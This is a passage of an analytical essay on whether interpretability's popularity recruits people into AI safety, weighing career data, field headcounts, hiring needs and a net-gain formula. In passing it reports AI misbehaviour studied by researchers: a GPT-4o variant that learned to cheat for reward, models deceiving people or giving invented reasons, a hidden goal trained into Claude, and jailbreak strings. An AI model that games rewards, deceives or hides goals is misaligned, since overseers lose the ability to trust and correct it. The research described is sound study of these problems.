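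Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability against Segerie in 2023, commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He worried that asking researchers to plan for impact steers them away from important discoveries, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. He also thought much of AI safety had given up on solving alignment and was instead producing evidence to persuade politicians.

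Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. They disagreed about whether a large group of people making modest improvements would reliably help, though neither thought a single project would.

Their disagreement matters to the recruitment argument because it affects how valuable it is for recruits to move from interpretability to other safety work. Ngo said that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, were about the only parts of AI safety he felt confident were good. He was unsure whether evaluations and most governance work helped at all. A recruit's move from interpretability to evaluations may therefore be a loss in Ngo's view but could easily be a gain in Shah's.

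Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared pragmatic methods to fixing software by switching settings on and off until it works. The fix may fail later, and nobody will know why. He thought deeper understanding was more likely to remain useful as AI systems changed.

Gao also thought the ambitious research was making progress. The 2022 Mary-and-John explanation of GPT-2 Small involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His group could now explain similarly complex behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the comparison is imperfect, because the group had trained new models designed to be easier to understand.

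One commenter replied that nobody could hold all the detail of a large AI system in their head. The commenter did not see why Gao called the approach ambitious instead of pragmatic if he would settle for partial explanations that work better than the alternatives. The two camps may disagree more about what to call their experiments than about which ones to run.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects on more practical grounds that methods using a model's internals take extra work, yet under the pragmatic approach they have to compete with simpler methods that don't use them. A project could reveal something true about a model and still end because it did not improve a score. Over time, researchers might keep the projects that do best on the chosen task and drop those that teach them the most. The essay advises people to commit either to understanding models or to improving a particular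 result.

This is a real risk, but the DeepMind team has a partial answer. Some proxy tasks test understanding directly, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, as with Anthropic's variant of Claude. A team can also use its explanation to predict, for example, which small change to a prompt will stop a model deceiving people, and then test the prediction. The essay's objection applies better to projects that measure success only by a higher score.

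*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which researchers train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity, and make the assistant pass its information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. The assistant might then understand the model thoroughly while people only ask it practical questions. If this works, interpretability may need fewer people to trace circuits by hand and more to train and check such assistants, work that is closer to the rest of machine learning.

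A long-time sceptic of mechanistic interpretability welcomed the DeepMind team's announcement and thanked Nanda for writing it. "Most people pivot quietly," he wrote. If he is right, the known changes of direction are a small and unusual sample, and following a fixed group of people would be more informative.

### What happened to the authors

Two papers provide such a group. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) has five authors, and the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29. Conmy worked on both, so the group has 33 people. The table lists someone as working in a subject only if a later source, or a current page about them, describes what they do. An affiliation printed on the paper is not enough. Everyone else is listed as unknown, including people whose current work would be easy to learn by asking them.

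| Paper | Authors | Still in interpretability | Other safety work | Outside safety | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* | 29 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Both, counting Conmy once | 33 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 26 |

Shlegeris is the one person in other safety work. The six in interpretability are Conmy, Nanda, Sharkey, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, David Bau of Northeastern University, and Tom McGrath of Goodfire. One of the unknown authors listed his affiliation as METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, so he may also be in other safety work.

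Because so many cases are unknown, the share who have moved to other safety work could be from 3 per cent (one of 33) to 82 per cent (27 of 33). The people with clear records also tend to be the best known, and someone who runs a prominent interpretability team is easy to find and likely to still work in interpretability.

Even among the seven clear cases, the count depends on what qualifies as moving on. Nanda, Conmy and Lindsey belong to teams that have turned towards pragmatic work. Four of the seven have moved on if that counts, and one has if it doesn't.

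Conmy's career shows that the boundary between interpretability and other safety work can be blurred. After the Mary-and-John paper, he helped lead a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. In one test, the researchers asked models which of magnesium and aluminium has the larger atomic number, then asked again with the two elements in reverse order. Models sometimes gave inconsistent answers and invented reasons for both. Conmy was still trying to explain models' behaviour, but by studying what they wrote instead of tracing their internal parts.

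The labels that others give researchers are no more reliable. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists Sharkey among the people associated with pragmatic interpretability. But his team is known for methods that break a network's learned numbers into simpler parts, and Gao names those methods as a promising route to full understanding.

Published authors are also unlike typical recruits. The 29 people who wrote the 2025 review were already interpretability experts, and they have had little time to leave the field. The 2022 paper is a better test because more time has passed, but it has only five authors, and they worked with an organisation that changed direction. Some authors were senior researchers who were interested in AI safety before interpretability. Neither author list would include someone who did one weekend interpretability project in 2022 and now works on evaluations,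 although the recruitment argument is about people like her.

### What people can take with them

Researchers can move to other safety work more easily if their skills are useful there, and the DeepMind team thinks many interpretability skills are. Interpretability researchers know how to read and change a model's internal activity, which can help them fix a test or build a misuse detector that needs little compute. They are also used to investigating a strange behaviour until they have found its cause and ruled out other explanations.

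This second skill doesn't require studying a model's internals. The researchers who changed the instructions in the shutdown study had to rule out other explanations, much as beginners do in the Mary-and-John exercise. Beginners also learn to write and run experiments in code, which most technical safety research requires.

But interpretability training may matter less than who chooses it. The DeepMind team notes that safety researchers who like experimental science have historically tended to choose mechanistic interpretability. These researchers might have been just as careful if they had started in evaluations. Comparing people who applied to both interpretability and evaluations streams but got into only one would help separate the effect of the training from the effect of who chooses it.

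Other skills carry over less well. Many beginners learn on GPT-2 Small, but the DeepMind team thinks such models differ so much from the newest ones that a result may be specific to the small model. Common interpretability methods are also harder to apply to models that write long chains of reasoning. Such a model picks its words partly at random and then builds on them, so a researcher cannot trace one continuous computation from the question to the answer. Experience in improving sparse autoencoders' accuracy scores is even more specialised, since the team no longer considers those scores a good measure of progress.

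Interpretability researchers may also have to unlearn a preference for elaborate methods. The DeepMind team noticed this bias in itself and now advises people to spend a few days on simple methods, such as changing the prompt, before trying anything complicated. Someone who came to interpretability for its mathematics may find this advice disappointing.

### Reasons to leave or stay

Segerie is probably the clearest example of the recruit he describes. He recalled giving a talk on the risks of AI, followed by a presentation on interpretability, after which someone asked what the point of interpretability was, a question he called problematic. By the time he published his critique in 2023, interpretability was no longer his priority, although he still thought the research was commendable.

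His career fits the recruitment argument well, since he entered the field through interpretability and then found work he considered more useful. But he was already looking for a new use for his skills and might have come across AI safety another way, though he doesn't say how likely that was.

Nanda has kept his job and his team but changed much of what they do, partly because sparse autoencoders disappointed him and partly because the models changed. Dangerous-looking behaviour was mostly hypothetical when he started, but he could investigate it in more capable models. On this account, interpretability researchers may move towards practical safety work because AI has changed, regardless of what first attracted them to interpretability.

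Others stay in interpretability because they expect its standing to improve. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts recalls that language generation was a niche topic before it came to define AI. Reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the most popular topic in the field around 2022. Seeing these changes has made him reluctant to steer people away from a subject that might turn out to be important.

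Curiosity also keeps people in interpretability. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay was using sheaves, an abstract way to fit local information together, to study whether explanations that each work on some of the data could fail to combine into one for the whole model. Someone like this might not have been interested in a job testing chatbots, and might have little wish to move to one later. The DeepMind team expects curiosity-driven research to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it appealing.

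### Moves into interpretability and into business

People also move into interpretability from other safety work. Sharkey's earlier research included a study of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. He then worked on interpretability at Conjecture, Apollo and Goodfire. A count of only the people who leave interpretability would therefore exaggerate how much the rest of AI safety gains. The net number is

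net moves = people moving from interpretability to other safety work − people moving the other way

Shlegeris would count as someone who moved out of interpretability and Sharkey as someone who moved into it, but neither case is good evidence that the field attracts outsiders.

Researchers can also work in commercial interpretability. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* introduces McGrath as chief scientist of Goodfire. Goodfire says its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It wants people to be able to understand, debug and shape AI as they do software. In *Our Series B*, Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and named the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft among its partners.

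A researcher who leaves a safety team for such a company may run almost the same experiments as before, but to improve a medical model's predictions for a hospital. That work may be valuable, but it has little to do with preventing an AI catastrophe.

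## What the attraction costs

Interpretability's popularity could harm AI safety in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others. Interpretability certainly takes up mentors' time and charitable money that could go to other safety research. It has also helped at least one team design a new kind of language model, though the effect on the pace of AI is unclear. The claim that fierce competition drives good people away rests on anecdotes. The best-known complaint, that too many newcomers choose interpretability, was stronger in 2023 than it is now.

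### The dispute over numbers

Segerie made that complaint in his 2023 critique, citing interpretability's popularity at ARENA, ML4Good and Apart Research's hackathons. He thought people should spread out over more approaches because they are so unsure what will work. He also thought governance in particular would reduce the risk more for the same effort. He partly blamed himself, because he had steered too many students towards interpretability. He was less sure that too many senior researchers worked on it.

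Richard Ngo defended the research but wrote that, going by Segerie's figures for junior researchers, people were "probably overweighting it". His concession depends on those figures, and the organiser of the ARENA course disputed what the most striking one showed.

Segerie had listed some neglected alternatives to interpretability, but Ngo replied that Segerie had not shown why they were valuable. Ngo thought most research on coordination, such as agreements between companies or governments, helps people act now but teaches them little about how to do better later. He thought people chose interpretability mainly because they saw nothing equally promising, so the best way to draw them to other research was to explain clearly why it was worth doing. Segerie admitted that he had not yet made the case for governance, but he thought AI might soon cause a catastrophe through misuse or gross negligence,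 and he wanted to deal with that danger first.

If Ngo is right about the alternatives, AI safety loses little when someone chooses interpretability over them. Another commenter defended the junior researchers on different grounds, saying that interpretability was almost the only subject they could work on productively. Even if the findings were useless, the commenter argued, the endless puzzles would teach technical skills. This defence has since weakened, because beginners can now take courses and join hackathons on several other safety subjects.

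### Where people work

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the staff of technical AI safety organisations in September 2025. It counts full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one, and puts each organisation in a single category. Adding up the entries gives these totals for five of the categories:

| Category | Full-time equivalents | Share of about 620 |
|---|---|---|
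| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| Language model safety | 82 | 13% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |

Most of the others work at organisations that do a mixture of research.

Interpretability's share is uncertain because the largest companies do several kinds of research. The count lists all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability, but none of Google DeepMind's 30 or OpenAI's 15. The share could be anywhere from 13 to 27 per cent, depending on how these 85 people divide their time. The count also misses many academics, as one of them pointed out in the comments. Including them might raise the share, because interpretability is the most common safety topic at the main machine-learning conferences.

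*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering networks and 50 to 100 on sparse autoencoders and similar tools, but only 5 to 50 on AI control. The same person can appear under several topics, so the figures can't be added together. The reviewers also warn that they were not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

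Both sources suggest that interpretability is still one of the largest branches of technical safety research and far larger than AI control. But the work Segerie preferred has grown faster. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the number of people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, while the technical total rose from about 300 to 600. Some of the non-technical growth may only reflect a more thorough search and generous counting. For example, the 2025 non-technical total includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, although someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

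The share of beginners who start in interpretability has probably fallen too, at least at MATS, which decided after winter 2023–24 to give more places to other subjects. Segerie's description of a field where nearly all juniors start in interpretability is therefore out of date there, partly because organisers had come to share his worry.

### What employers need

Employers mostly say they are short of experienced people. In interviews that MATS held in late 2025, the main problem at technical organisations was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others, so they hired only people who needed little help. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports much the same from ten or more hiring managers, who wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks of AI.

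80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) lists research managers, executives who have run teams of 30 or more, founders, and mid-career professionals. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and experience as a project manager or executive coach can be enough. But people who want to work on AI safety generally prefer to do research themselves.

These sources overlap because Ryan Kidd supplied the list for 80,000 Hours and helped direct the MATS interviews. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the subject, reaches a similar conclusion but draws on the same interviews.

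MATS did not break its findings down by research area, so they don't show that interpretability has too many people and evaluations too few. Both could be short of managers. If so, persuading a recent graduate to choose evaluations over interpretability would not fix the shortage, but it might help a great deal if someone with ten years of management experience ran a team instead of starting again as a junior interpretability researcher.

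Of the specific fields short of people, security is the clearest case. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes an analysis of job advertisements in which nearly half of the positions at AI companies required information security skills, although few programmes teach them to people entering AI safety. If interpretability has drawn people away from security, they are more likely to be software engineers who could have done either than people from mathematics, who might not have made good security engineers.

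Research careers in general may divert more people from other roles than interpretability does. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* argues that capable young people who would make good programme managers or founders enter research fellowships because the path is clear and employers recognise it. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* similarly complains that almost all entry programmes are for researchers. An exciting subject probably adds to the appeal of research, but a famous fellowship on evaluations could divert the same people.

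Employers still want people who can run small experiments quickly, which interpretability courses teach beginners to do. But the organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for such work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. They thought judgement about which questions to pursue would become more valuable. Nanda tries to teach this judgement to his scholars, so their training may keep its value longer than a beginner's course in the standard methods.

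### Rejected applicants

Interpretability streams at MATS were among the most competitive. Segerie also wrote that people tried hard to get in, were turned down and lost motivation. He called this an important recent problem but gave no figures for how many stopped trying.

Competition has since become fiercer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, even though 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to complete one in 2026. Selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so programmes probably turn away some excellent people by chance. Many fellowships also leave places unfilled because too few applicants meet their standard, and a subject that attracts better applicants could still help them.

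*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* gives a first-hand account of rejection. After completing a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, the writer expected to move on easily, but applied to one fellowship after another for six months without success. They were still engaged enough to write about the problem afterwards.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One had gone through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Many candidates got so little feedback that they could not tell whether they lacked a skill, had described their experience badly or had applied at the wrong time. This must discourage some of them, but we can't tell from the interviews how many gave up. Most of these people had responded to an earlier article on the subject,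 so they were probably more persistent than average. They were also applying for all kinds of AI safety work, not just interpretability.

Applicants rejected from an interpretability stream may still have a chance at another, since most of the people who reached the last stage at MATS in summer 2026 had also applied to streams on other subjects. Nanda's separate application process takes more work, about 12 hours per applicant. If 300 people applied, they would together spend 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, competing for about 32 places in the online phase. Most of that time would go into unsuccessful applications, though each applicant would end up with a piece of research to show someone else.

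MATS could learn more by looking up, after two years, the 63 people whom mentors ranked in summer 2026 but who got no offer. It could then compare those who came closest to an offer with the applicants who only just got in. If many of the near misses had left AI safety while the people just admitted had stayed, Segerie's worry would have good support. MATS would also need to check whether people rejected by interpretability streams left more often than people rejected by other streams.

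### Mentors and money

Mentors' time and funded places are limited, so giving either to an interpretability project can leave less for other research. This tradeoff is easier to judge for funded places. In winter 2024–25, MATS's prospective mentors wanted far more scholars than the program could take, so each place given to interpretability could have gone to someone in another branch of AI safety.

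Mentors are harder to reassign. An interpretability specialist might supervise a project on detecting lies well, but could do little to help someone write regulations. If the specialist would otherwise have taken no students, students in other branches of AI safety lose nothing. Nanda's turn towards pragmatic work shows that some mentors can change what their students work on.

Whether funding for interpretability takes money from other safety work depends on the source. 80,000 Hours reported plenty of funding for new organisations, especially for-profit companies in interpretability and security. Goodfire's investors would probably not have given their money to a governance charity instead, but an AI safety funder that makes an interpretability grant could have paid for evaluations. There are only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers in the world, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*,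 so their time for reviewing interpretability proposals is also scarce. Conference reviewers are short of time too, and the large number of AI-written papers has made the shortage worse.

People disagree about how much another interpretability researcher adds. After MATS published an earlier set of interviews in 2024, a reader suggested that if 100 people were already working on interpretability, they would have done most of the easy research. One of the MATS writers replied that many research programmes could each take on more than 100 people if they had enough managers and money. But he said he would rather have five experimenters working with a manager and a strong conceptual thinker than 30 experimenters alone. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team called managers its most important hire.

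Both views are informed guesses, but they agree that a crowded team gains less from another beginner who needs close supervision than from a manager. Interpretability's success at attracting juniors can therefore make its shortage of supervisors worse.

### Attractive results

Researchers drawn to a subject because it is fascinating may judge its results too generously. Segerie thought this had happened in interpretability. In 2023 other researchers had found, without interpreting the models' internals, strings of text that made several leading language models obey harmful requests. Segerie suspected that the safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability researchers had found the same attack by studying internal activity.

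He had also organised two hackathons on models that rely on misleading patterns in their training data. He strongly encouraged participants to use interpretability, but nobody did. He admitted that this was weak evidence, since people at a short event may choose the tools they know. Still, it suggests that interesting research is not automatically useful for solving practical problems.

Attractive results can mislead readers when researchers publish only what they managed to explain. Suppose they can explain only five of a network's 100 components, and publish those five explanations. Each one is sound, but readers may think the whole network is nearly as easy to understand. A commenter on Segerie's critique thought published examples were heavily selected in this way and that, even so, most explanations performed worse than much smaller models. The commenter suggested choosing components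 at random and seeing how many anyone could explain.

The best reply is that interpretability researchers have found ways to correct themselves. In 2023 a Google DeepMind researcher was losing enthusiasm for working out by hand how models do small tasks. He wanted more projects with practical goals, such as fixing a fault in a model, because this "keeps you honest". If researchers have misunderstood the model, the fix will probably fail. DeepMind's interpretability team later changed course for similar reasons. The change suggests that the field's appeal distorted priorities for a while, but that disappointing results could outweigh that appeal.

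Some of the tools that attract people to interpretability have also been useful. OpenAI researchers studied a version of GPT-4o that had learned to get rewards by cheating. Neither this version nor the original gave misaligned answers on their main behavioural test, but when the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, they found that a feature connected with a "toxic persona" was more active in the cheating version. This doesn't prove that the model would have behaved badly elsewhere, but it gave them a reason to investigate further that the test results had not.

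It is therefore reasonable to think that appeal has affected which problems interpretability researchers choose. It is much less clear that interpretability has been affected more than other research, which also has fashionable methods and favourite benchmarks. Safety-washing could make the problem worse, since a company may prefer to publicise the results that look best.

### Faster AI development

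Segerie's most serious worry was that interpretability could speed up the development of the technology it is supposed to make safer. A company can easily measure whether a new design makes a model faster or more accurate, but it has no comparable measure of safety. He therefore expected companies to find it easier to use new knowledge to build more powerful models than to improve supervision.

H3, a language model design that alarmed some people in AI safety in 2023, is the strongest documented example. Most language models compare each word with all the words before it, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. H3's designers were working on a method that needed less, and tested earlier versions on small artificial tasks. One task, modelled on induction heads, required the model to recall what had followed a particular symbol earlier in the text. The earlier versions did badly,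 so the designers built a component that could do the task.

The link to interpretability is clear, but it may not have mattered much. Anyone can test whether a model copies a repeated sequence without looking inside the model. Segerie made this point elsewhere in his critique, arguing that behavioural tests deserved the credit for discovering how suddenly models learn to copy. H3's designers might have chosen a similar task even if nobody had found an induction head.

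Segerie also quoted Peter Barnett, who had long doubted that interpretability contributed much to more powerful AI. Barnett knew of only two papers in which it had done so for language models, both from the same laboratory. He thought most improvements other than larger scale had come from testing designs by trial and error. But he became more worried when someone pointed out that this gets more expensive as models get larger, since researchers might then look to interpretability for hints about what to try.

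Segerie's other example is the logit lens, a method that shows which word a model would choose if it stopped partway through its processing. If that word is already the right one, a developer can save time by skipping the remaining steps. Researchers had published a way to speed up models using a very similar idea, but their paper did not cite the logit lens. They may have thought of the idea independently, in which case interpretability research did not contribute to the speedup.

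The ICML 2026 paper on making induction heads form faster is a more direct case, since its method is meant to speed up learning. But none of these examples shows that the most powerful models arrived sooner. Estimating that would require knowing which designs AI companies use and how long the companies would have taken to discover them without interpretability.

People trained in safety programmes could also speed up AI development, although the available surveys found few alumni in capabilities jobs. Segerie suspected that *Distill* also did harm by making machine learning so fascinating that more people entered the profession. This is a guess, and the same concern would apply to any good explanation of how AI works.

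Ngo strongly disagreed that people should avoid useful work if it might encourage others to do harm. He accepted that such arguments could be right in theory, but thought that in practice they often made people reject good work for not being perfect. Secrecy would also make interpretability less useful for recruiting, since it would reduce the field's appeal along with the risk.

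## Estimating the net effect

Whether interpretability's popularity does more good than harm depends on a few quantities, which a short formula can combine. Nobody has measured most of them well, but the formula shows which ones could reverse the answer.

Let c be the share of entrants who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety, and d the share diverted from another branch of it. Let r be the share of entrants who stay in AI safety, and s the share of those remaining who have moved from interpretability to other safety work. A year of other safety work counts as 1, and a year of interpretability as v. For simplicity, this estimate assumes that r and s are the same for both groups and ignores the cost of training programmes.

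### The formula

If an entrant stays in AI safety, a year of their work is worth on average

m = s + (1 − s)v

because a share s does other safety work and the rest do interpretability. A counterfactual entrant who stays adds m, since they would otherwise have added nothing. A diverted entrant who stays would have done other safety work worth 1, so the field loses 1 − m, which equals (1 − s)(1 − v). This loss comes only from the diverted entrants who are still in interpretability, because the others have gone back to the kind of work they would have done anyway. Weighting each group by its size and by retention gives

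net gain per entrant = r × [c(s + (1 − s)v) − d(1 − s)(1 − v)]

If the alternative were a world without interpretability, every entrant would be either counterfactual or diverted, so c and d would add up to 1. But a funder or course organiser can usually only make interpretability less prominent, and some people would still find it. They would do the same work either way, so they add nothing to the net gain, and c and d can add up to less than 1.

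### If interpretability has no direct value

To isolate the indirect benefit, set v to 0. This assumes that interpretability's findings never make AI any safer. The formula becomes

net gain per entrant = r × [cs − d(1 − s)]

and the gain is positive only if

s > d / (c + d)

For example, if there are as many diverted entrants as counterfactual ones, more than half of the people who stay must move on. If nobody is diverted, only a few need to move on.

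Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is 0.4, d is 0.2 and r is 0.8. Of 100 entrants, 40 are counterfactual and 20 are diverted, of whom 32 and 16 respectively stay in the field. If a quarter of each remaining group moves to other safety work, that work gains eight person-years a year from the counterfactual entrants but loses 12 from the diverted entrants still in interpretability. The table compares this with two other cases.

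| Value of interpretability (v) | Share who move on (s) | Gain from counterfactual entrants | Loss from diverted entrants | Net, in person-years a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| 0 | 50% | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 20 | 6 | +14 |

With these inputs and v at 0, the field breaks even only if at least a third of the people who stay move on to other safety work. If only a quarter do, attracting twice as many people doubles the loss. So someone who thinks interpretability has no direct value can defend it as a recruiting tool only if enough recruits make that move.

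Even a small direct value makes a large difference. If a quarter move on, the gain is zero when a year of interpretability is worth one ninth as much as a year of other safety work. For any v, the gain is positive if m, the average value of a year's work by someone who stays, is greater than d / (c + d).

### Changing the assumptions

Retention changes the size of the result but not its sign, because it multiplies everything else. Most retention figures describe people who completed selective fellowships. If only 10 per cent of all entrants stayed, the loss of 4 in the table would shrink to 0.5, and the gain of 8 would shrink to 1.

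Diverted entrants probably move on more often than counterfactual ones, since they were already heading for another branch. If both groups have the same retention, this doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the average share who move on. A difference in retention would change the result. If 90 per cent of diverted entrants stay but only 75 per cent of counterfactual ones do, perhaps because the counterfactual entrants care less about AI risk, average retention is still 80 per cent, but the gain falls from 8 to 6.

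Time matters more, because few people change subject in their first year and so the losses from diversion come before most of the gains. Suppose v is still 0 and retention is still 80 per cent. If nobody has moved on in the first year, a quarter have in the second, and half have from the third year onwards, the yearly results are −16, −4 and then +8. The total becomes positive only in the fifth year. After three years it is −12, so on these assumptions the effect is a net loss for anyone who expects dangerous AI by then.

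The formula also assumes that recruits do not take places from other people. If a counterfactual entrant gets a MATS place that would have gone to a committed evaluations researcher, who then leaves the field, the gain is much smaller than m.

Finally, v could be above 1 or below 0. If interpretability is more valuable than most other safety work, as Richard Ngo's comments suggest he believes, v is above 1, which makes diversion a gain and moving on a loss. If interpretability mainly helps companies build more powerful models, as Segerie feared it might, v could be negative.

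There is little agreement about v. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, says that many earlier studies assumed that understanding a model makes it safer, but that this assumption remains largely untested. It also asks whether people could do the same safety tasks just as well without interpretability. If they could, v would be low even if every finding were correct.

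Experts were more hopeful a few years ago. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them, held between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance, and evaluations that test a model's behaviour from outside, so most would presumably have put v well above zero. But they were not a representative sample, and the interviews took place before sparse autoencoders disappointed many researchers.

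### How people come to AI safety

The hardest quantity to estimate is c, because it depends on what people would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. One way to start is to ask people in the field how they entered it. Several surveys have done something like this, but none of those described here gives the share of people who came because of interpretability.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that the funder Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60 per cent named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in choosing their path. Fieldbuilding here means recruiting and training people and building the institutions they need, through fellowships, university groups, podcasts and much else. The figure doesn't separate people won over by an interpretability course from those won over by a governance fellowship.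 80,000 Hours also counts itself among these projects, so it has an interest in the result.

The same article shows how much an estimate can depend on a guess about c. BlueDot Impact's introductory courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time on AI safety. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of these people only about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, so it credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. On that assumption, about 909 of every 1,000 entrants would have joined anyway, so c is about 0.09.

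That is far below the 0.4 in the worked example. If c were 0.09 for interpretability, with d still at 0.2 and v at 0, 69 per cent of the people who stayed would have to move on for the field to break even. The 10 per cent is 80,000 Hours' deliberately modest assumption about a different kind of project, so it is not evidence about interpretability. But a c of 0.09 is as plausible as 0.4, and it roughly doubles the share who would have to move on.

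An older survey looked at how people first came across the ideas behind the field. In 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked people doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future, how they first encountered effective altruism or related ideas, including writings on the risk of human extinction. Personal contact was the most common answer, playing some part in 79 of 217 cases. Others named a website, a book, a blog or a local group. A few named a class, but only one named a computer science class.

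This survey could hardly have found an effect of mechanistic interpretability. Half of the respondents had first encountered the ideas by about 2015, five years before Chris Olah's team began using the term. The survey was also about effective altruism, which someone can know about for years before taking an interest in AI.

Its method would still suit a new survey. Respondents told their stories in their own words, and a researcher gave each story up to three labels, which was necessary in about 15 per cent of cases. If a friend had only mentioned a book, the researcher credited the book, on the grounds that anyone could have mentioned it but only that book would have had the same effect. A survey on interpretability would need a similar rule for a student whose friend sent her an article about Golden Gate Claude.

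Writing about AI risk probably drew in many of the field's early members. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit the essays and Harry Potter fan fiction of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with helping them decide to join. Transformer gives no figures, and prominent researchers tend to have joined early, when there was little else to read on AI risk.

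*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* compares academics and industry professionals who were interested in AI safety in early 2021. The academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while the professionals wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. Interpretability offers many ready-made projects, so it may suit academics, but the survey did not cover what had first interested them in AI safety.

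*Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, a survey of people already engaged with the subject, came closer. Its organisers planned to compare people's first exposure to AI safety with the arguments they now found convincing, and expected about 100 responses. That sample could give only a rough answer, because if ten of 100 respondents named interpretability, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 per cent.

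Even an exact share would not equal c. Someone may first hear about AI safety through an interpretability video when they would certainly have heard about it elsewhere a month later. They would name interpretability without being a counterfactual entrant. Another person may hear about AI safety from a friend, find it too speculative, and join only after discovering that the field includes experiments on real models. That person might be a counterfactual entrant without naming interpretability. A survey should therefore also ask what people would have done if they had never come across interpretability.

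### Rival explanations for growth

AI safety has grown while interpretability has been popular. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full-time on the risks of advanced AI rose from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Interpretability may have caused some of this growth, but these figures alone are not enough to estimate how much.

The same rise in entrants could mean that interpretability helps the field or harms it. Suppose the number of people entering AI safety each year rises from 100 to 300, and the number starting in interpretability rises from 30 to 90. Perhaps ChatGPT made 200 more people worry about AI, and interpretability diverted 60 of them who would have been happy to work on evaluations. Or perhaps those 60 are counterfactual, because they came only to study how neural networks work, and the other 140 came for other reasons. If v is 0, 80 per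 cent of the 60 stay in the field and half of those who stay move to other safety work, the field loses 24 person-years of work a year in the first case and gains 24 in the second.

Besides better AI, funding has also helped AI safety grow. Coefficient Giving began funding the field in 2015 and focused at first on building institutions and helping to train experts. More money pays for more jobs and fellowships, which attract people whatever the research is about. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to language models, but thinks the field would have grown much less without active recruitment and training.

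The field also became more practical. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* classifies 67 per cent of the field's notable events from 2005 to 2013 as foundations and strategy, but only 6 per cent of those from 2024 to 2026, when about 60 per cent were technical safety. A programmer who wanted to run experiments would have found little to do in 2010 and a great deal by 2025. Interpretability was part of that change, but the same programmer might have been equally willing to attack models to expose their faults.

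The mix of subjects within a programme is no better as evidence, because organisers such as MATS help to choose it.

### Comparing applicants near a cut-off

Researchers can use admission decisions to test whether a programme leads people to work on AI safety. People who only just get in are usually very similar to those who only just miss out. If many more of the first group work on AI safety two years later, the programme probably caused the difference.

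MATS's automatic score created a cut-off of this kind in summer 2026, but it was poorly suited to this purpose. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (10.0 is its number for that cohort) examines the 14 lowest-scoring people on the empirical track who passed the cut-off in the normal way. Mentors ranked none of them as people they would take. Barely passing therefore gave applicants almost no extra chance of a place, so comparing applicants just above and below the cut-off would show little effect even if a place at MATS had a large one.

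The comparison is even harder for interpretability because some people below the line had a much better chance than those just above it. Fourteen trainees from Neel Nanda's separate selection process had failed the automatic stage, but mentors ranked 57 per cent of them, mostly through that process.

The final decisions are more useful, because MATS could compare the 63 people on its waiting list with the 63 who only just received offers, leaving out anyone who later got a place from the list. If about 80 per cent of each group stayed in AI safety, chance would typically produce a gap of seven percentage points. The groups for interpretability streams alone would be much smaller, perhaps 27 people with offers and 14 without, and chance would typically produce a gap of about 13 points. MATS would need to combine several cohorts to detect anything but a very large effect.

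Such a study would estimate how a place in an interpretability stream affects people who have already applied to an AI safety programme. It could also show whether the place makes them more or less likely to work on other safety subjects later. But it would not measure c, because people who applied only because they had heard about interpretability would be among both the accepted and the rejected applicants, so comparing the two groups would not capture interpretability's effect on who applies.

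### Asking for a second choice

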